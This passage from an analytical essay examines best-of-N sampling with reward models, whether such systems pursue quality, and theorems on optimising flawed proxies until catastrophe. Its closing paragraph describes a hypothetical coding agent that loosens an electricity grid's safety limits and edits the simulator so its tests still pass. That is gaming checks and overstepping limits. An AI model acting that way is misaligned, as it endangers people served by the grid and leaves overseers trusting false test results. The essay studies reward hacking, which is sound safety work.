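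This knowledge would be easy to get. Since exploits make up 1% of the generator's answers, a thousand answers with gold labels would include about ten of them. But plain best-of-N can't use the information unless someone retrains the scorer or changes the selection rule. It also can't check a suspicious rating by repeating it, as a careful person would with a measurement, because an ordinary reward model would give the same answer the same rating.

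Composites that discount their ratings fit the failed-attempt reading better. An ensemble that penalises disagreement, or a scorer that marks down unfamiliar answers, roughly applies the Bayesian correction because it relies less on ratings that are likely to be wrong. Engineers added those penalties after seeing plain ratings fail, so the attempt to select for quality is largely the engineers' own.

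One can still defend the failed-attempt reading for plain best-of-N by assuming that the composite pursues quality but treats its scorer as fully reliable, and never adjusts when the outputs it selects turn out worse than their scores indicated.

### Four descriptions with the same outputs

This rescue is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the preferences of an irrational agent can't be deduced from its behaviour alone. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites this result as one reason it is so hard to specify what people want. Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. If we may assume any pattern of mistakes, we can fit almost any goal to the same actions.

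Best-of-N fits at least four such descriptions:

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| The highest rating | Picks the best option | The top-rated answer |
| The lowest rating | Always picks the worst option | The top-rated answer |
| The best answer | Trusts the scorer completely | The top-rated answer |
| None | Follows a fixed rule | The top-rated answer |

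More samples won't distinguish the four descriptions, since they predict the same winner for every pool. Nor will changing one part of the system. If an engineer replaces the scorer, all four predict the same new winner. If the designer adopts a new standard and leaves the scorer alone, all four predict no change, because a system that always takes its scores as correct will keep doing so. The causal test therefore rules out a composite that pursues quality and can detect a change in the standard, but not one that pursues quality and always takes its scores as correct. Preferring the simplest description doesn't settle the matter, as each takes only a few words.

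We might be unable to settle this question for a person or an animal, but we know that best-of-N chooses by running a short piece of code that compares ratings and keeps the largest. This rules out the interpretation that the system aims for low ratings and always fails, because the code contains no separate goal that it could fail to achieve. Rewriting the rule to put a minus sign before every rating and pick the smallest result would only change the notation.

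Knowing the code doesn't quite rule out the view that best-of-N pursues quality but trusts a misleading scorer. Ruling it out takes a further assumption, that evidence about whether something serves a system's goal must be able to affect what the system does. A patient who wants to be healthy but trusts a bad doctor meets this condition, because the patient may go elsewhere if the treatment keeps making things worse or a friend produces the medical records. Best-of-N with a frozen scorer doesn't meet it, since even attaching a perfectly accurate review to every candidate wouldn't change which one wins unless the scorer took the reviews as input. "It pursues quality, but its scorer misled it" is a more reasonable description of the larger system that includes the people who retrain the scorer.

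In the remaining description, the composite has no goal and only follows a rule. This description makes the same predictions as the first, and anyone who thinks a goal requires beliefs and desires will prefer it. Under the less demanding definition of an effective goal, the rule is how the composite pursues the rating.

### In the eye of the beholder

That definition was a choice, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that some such choice is unavoidable. In their view, nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's formal model, and two observers with different models may both be right.

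They begin with cases where behavioural measures can't identify a goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could, so its wandering looks no different from a search for cheese. The same is true if every path leads to the same black hole. In best-of-N, if all the candidates in a pool have the same gold score, every choice serves quality equally well, so the pool provides no evidence for or against the failed-attempt reading.

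Looking inside the system might seem to be a way out, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it works in general. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals don't leave a unique trace in a network, since many different sets of weights can do the same job. (A better classifier might succeed, as they acknowledge.)

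This problem affects the scorer in best-of-N but not the selection rule, which isn't a learned network and which anyone can read. We can be sure that the composite selects for the rating, but much less sure what the rating responds to. It might respond to helpfulness, to length and a confident tone, or to a mixture that has no name. So any description of what the scorer rewards still depends on the observer's choices. We can safely say that the composite pursues the rating partly because this claim leaves open what the rating measures.

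One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples favours the failed-attempt reading. In it, a mouse has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They hold that the mouse can still be directed towards cheese, because its surroundings partly determine its goal. By the same reasoning, the composite might still be directed at quality even if the scorer responds only to headings and confident phrasing, because people built the scorer to find quality and those features usually accompanied it.

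Much then depends on how the mouse responds when yellow things are not cheese. If someone fills the maze with yellow plastic, a living mouse will bite it, go hungry and learn to tell the difference. If a mouse kept collecting plastic for the rest of its life, the claim that it is really after cheese would be much less convincing. Best-of-N with a frozen scorer is like the second mouse. We can learn from the scorer's history what its designers were after, but nothing in the composite steers it back towards quality once the ratings diverge from it.

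Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to keep measuring, but to state their modelling assumptions openly. They suggest observing how systems behave in realistic simulations without first deciding what the systems want. A gold curve comes close to this, because a designer can measure it without deciding whether best-of-N sampling pursues the wrong goal or fails at the right one.

### What much stronger search would do

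The choice between these readings matters more to people who use the curves to predict what will happen with far more powerful systems. If optimizing an imperfect target hard enough always ends in disaster, the decline in gold reward at large N could be an early sign of it.

Cross and colleagues make this fear precise. They define an optimizer as any procedure that starts from an initial distribution over possible states, raises the expected value of its target as its power grows, and in the limit concentrates on the states with the highest target value. Best-of-N fits this definition, with N − 1 as the measure of power, if the generator can write every possible answer. They call a target catastrophic if, in the limit, every optimizer for it brings about the states that people value least. The scorer in the invented example is catastrophic because exploits have the highest rating and the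 lowest gold score of anything the generator writes.

They then ask how accurate a target has to be to rule this out. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1, that people don't consider any state perfect, and that they don't value all states equally. Then a single misjudged state is enough. In their example, a controller sets two switches at a railway junction, and the target is wrong about one of the four possible settings:

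| Setting | Value to people | Value to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If best-of-N drew its candidates at random from these four settings, expected value would fall from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.44 at N = 2 and 0.35 at N = 3. It would not rise first because the one mistake is so common.

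The theorem shows that a catastrophic target can exist within a given error rate, but not that training is likely to produce one. Judging that likelihood requires measurements of actual scorers, which look less alarming. With four current reward models, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples. The theorem also concerns unlimited power, which no experiment can reach. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation instead of relying only on training, for instance by choosing at random from the top fraction of options. Sriraman and Block proposed essentially the same rule for best-of-N.

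Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy for the designer's preferences over outcomes. They compare its results with two reference points:

- The contemporary value is the best that an agent can do without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
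- The primordial value is what a fully capable agent achieves when it maximises an objective unrelated to those preferences. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value well above it. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold V† between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

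$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with the stated probabilities. V̄ is the primordial value, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results behind it, and p measures how attainable outcomes are. Specifically, p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the outcome it could achieve most often, averaged over the possible environments. If outcomes are hard to attain, the designer needs a long list of alternatives, because naming one safe outcome isn't enough.

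With invented values of 0.5 for the threshold and 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiment would fall far short. (Reward models also start from language models that have absorbed a great deal of human writing, which contains information about preferences too.)

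The theorem needs two further conditions. Which outcomes the agent can bring about must be unrelated to which are good, and the values of different outcomes must be independent, so that the agent cannot learn about one from another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is a limitation. They relax it by dividing outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups, and argue that the information needed could still be enormous.

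Learned scorers clearly violate the independence condition. Aouad and colleagues trained theirs on answers to one set of prompts, and selecting answers with those scorers raised gold scores on prompts outside the training set. Judgments about some answers therefore carry over to others, though not reliably to the strangest ones. The curves mainly measure how far these judgments carry over, whereas the theorem largely assumes that they don't.

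A more basic difference is that, when best-of-N is translated into the model, there is no gap between the reference points and so no room for a safety threshold between them. Marklund and colleagues don't make this translation, but it is straightforward if the answer counts as the outcome, the pool as the environment and picking a candidate as the policy. An uninformed policy always outputs the first candidate, so the contemporary value is the baseline. If the composite's scorer assigns every distinct answer a random rating, the composite picks a random member of the same pool, so its expected gold is also the baseline as long as few answers repeat. The best unrelated scorer does at least as well as this random one.

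In the model, disaster comes from an agent that can reach outcomes that undirected behaviour almost never produces. Best-of-N can only choose among what the generator has just written. It would reach such outcomes only at absurdly large N, when each pool contained nearly everything the generator could write and most distinct candidates were gibberish. At smaller N, gold reward can fall below the baseline only if the scorer's errors favour bad answers.

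Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy will beat the contemporary value when optimised to a limited degree, provided that some of the default policies sometimes turn out better than others. They limit optimisation by penalising the agent's KL divergence from those defaults. The result matches the rising part of the best-of-N curves, but the experiments are stronger evidence for that part, because the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, while researchers have repeatedly found gains from limited selection with scorers they trained in the ordinary way.

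The match is much weaker at the other end. The theorem's catastrophes lie well below the contemporary value, whereas the averaged 2022 curves, as far as anyone has reported, only declined from their peaks. Those curves also covered a very limited kind of search. Suppose an exploit requires 20 particular choices in a row, and the generator makes each with probability 1/10. Best-of-N would need about 10²⁰ samples to find it. That is roughly 45 nats of selection, compared with 10 nats at N = 60,000. An agent that could plan might make all 20 choices deliberately.

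Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Best-of-N would produce both changes only if one of its N samples happened to contain them. Even a gold curve that was still rising at 60,000 samples would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same scorer would hold up against an agent that could work out why both changes raise its score.
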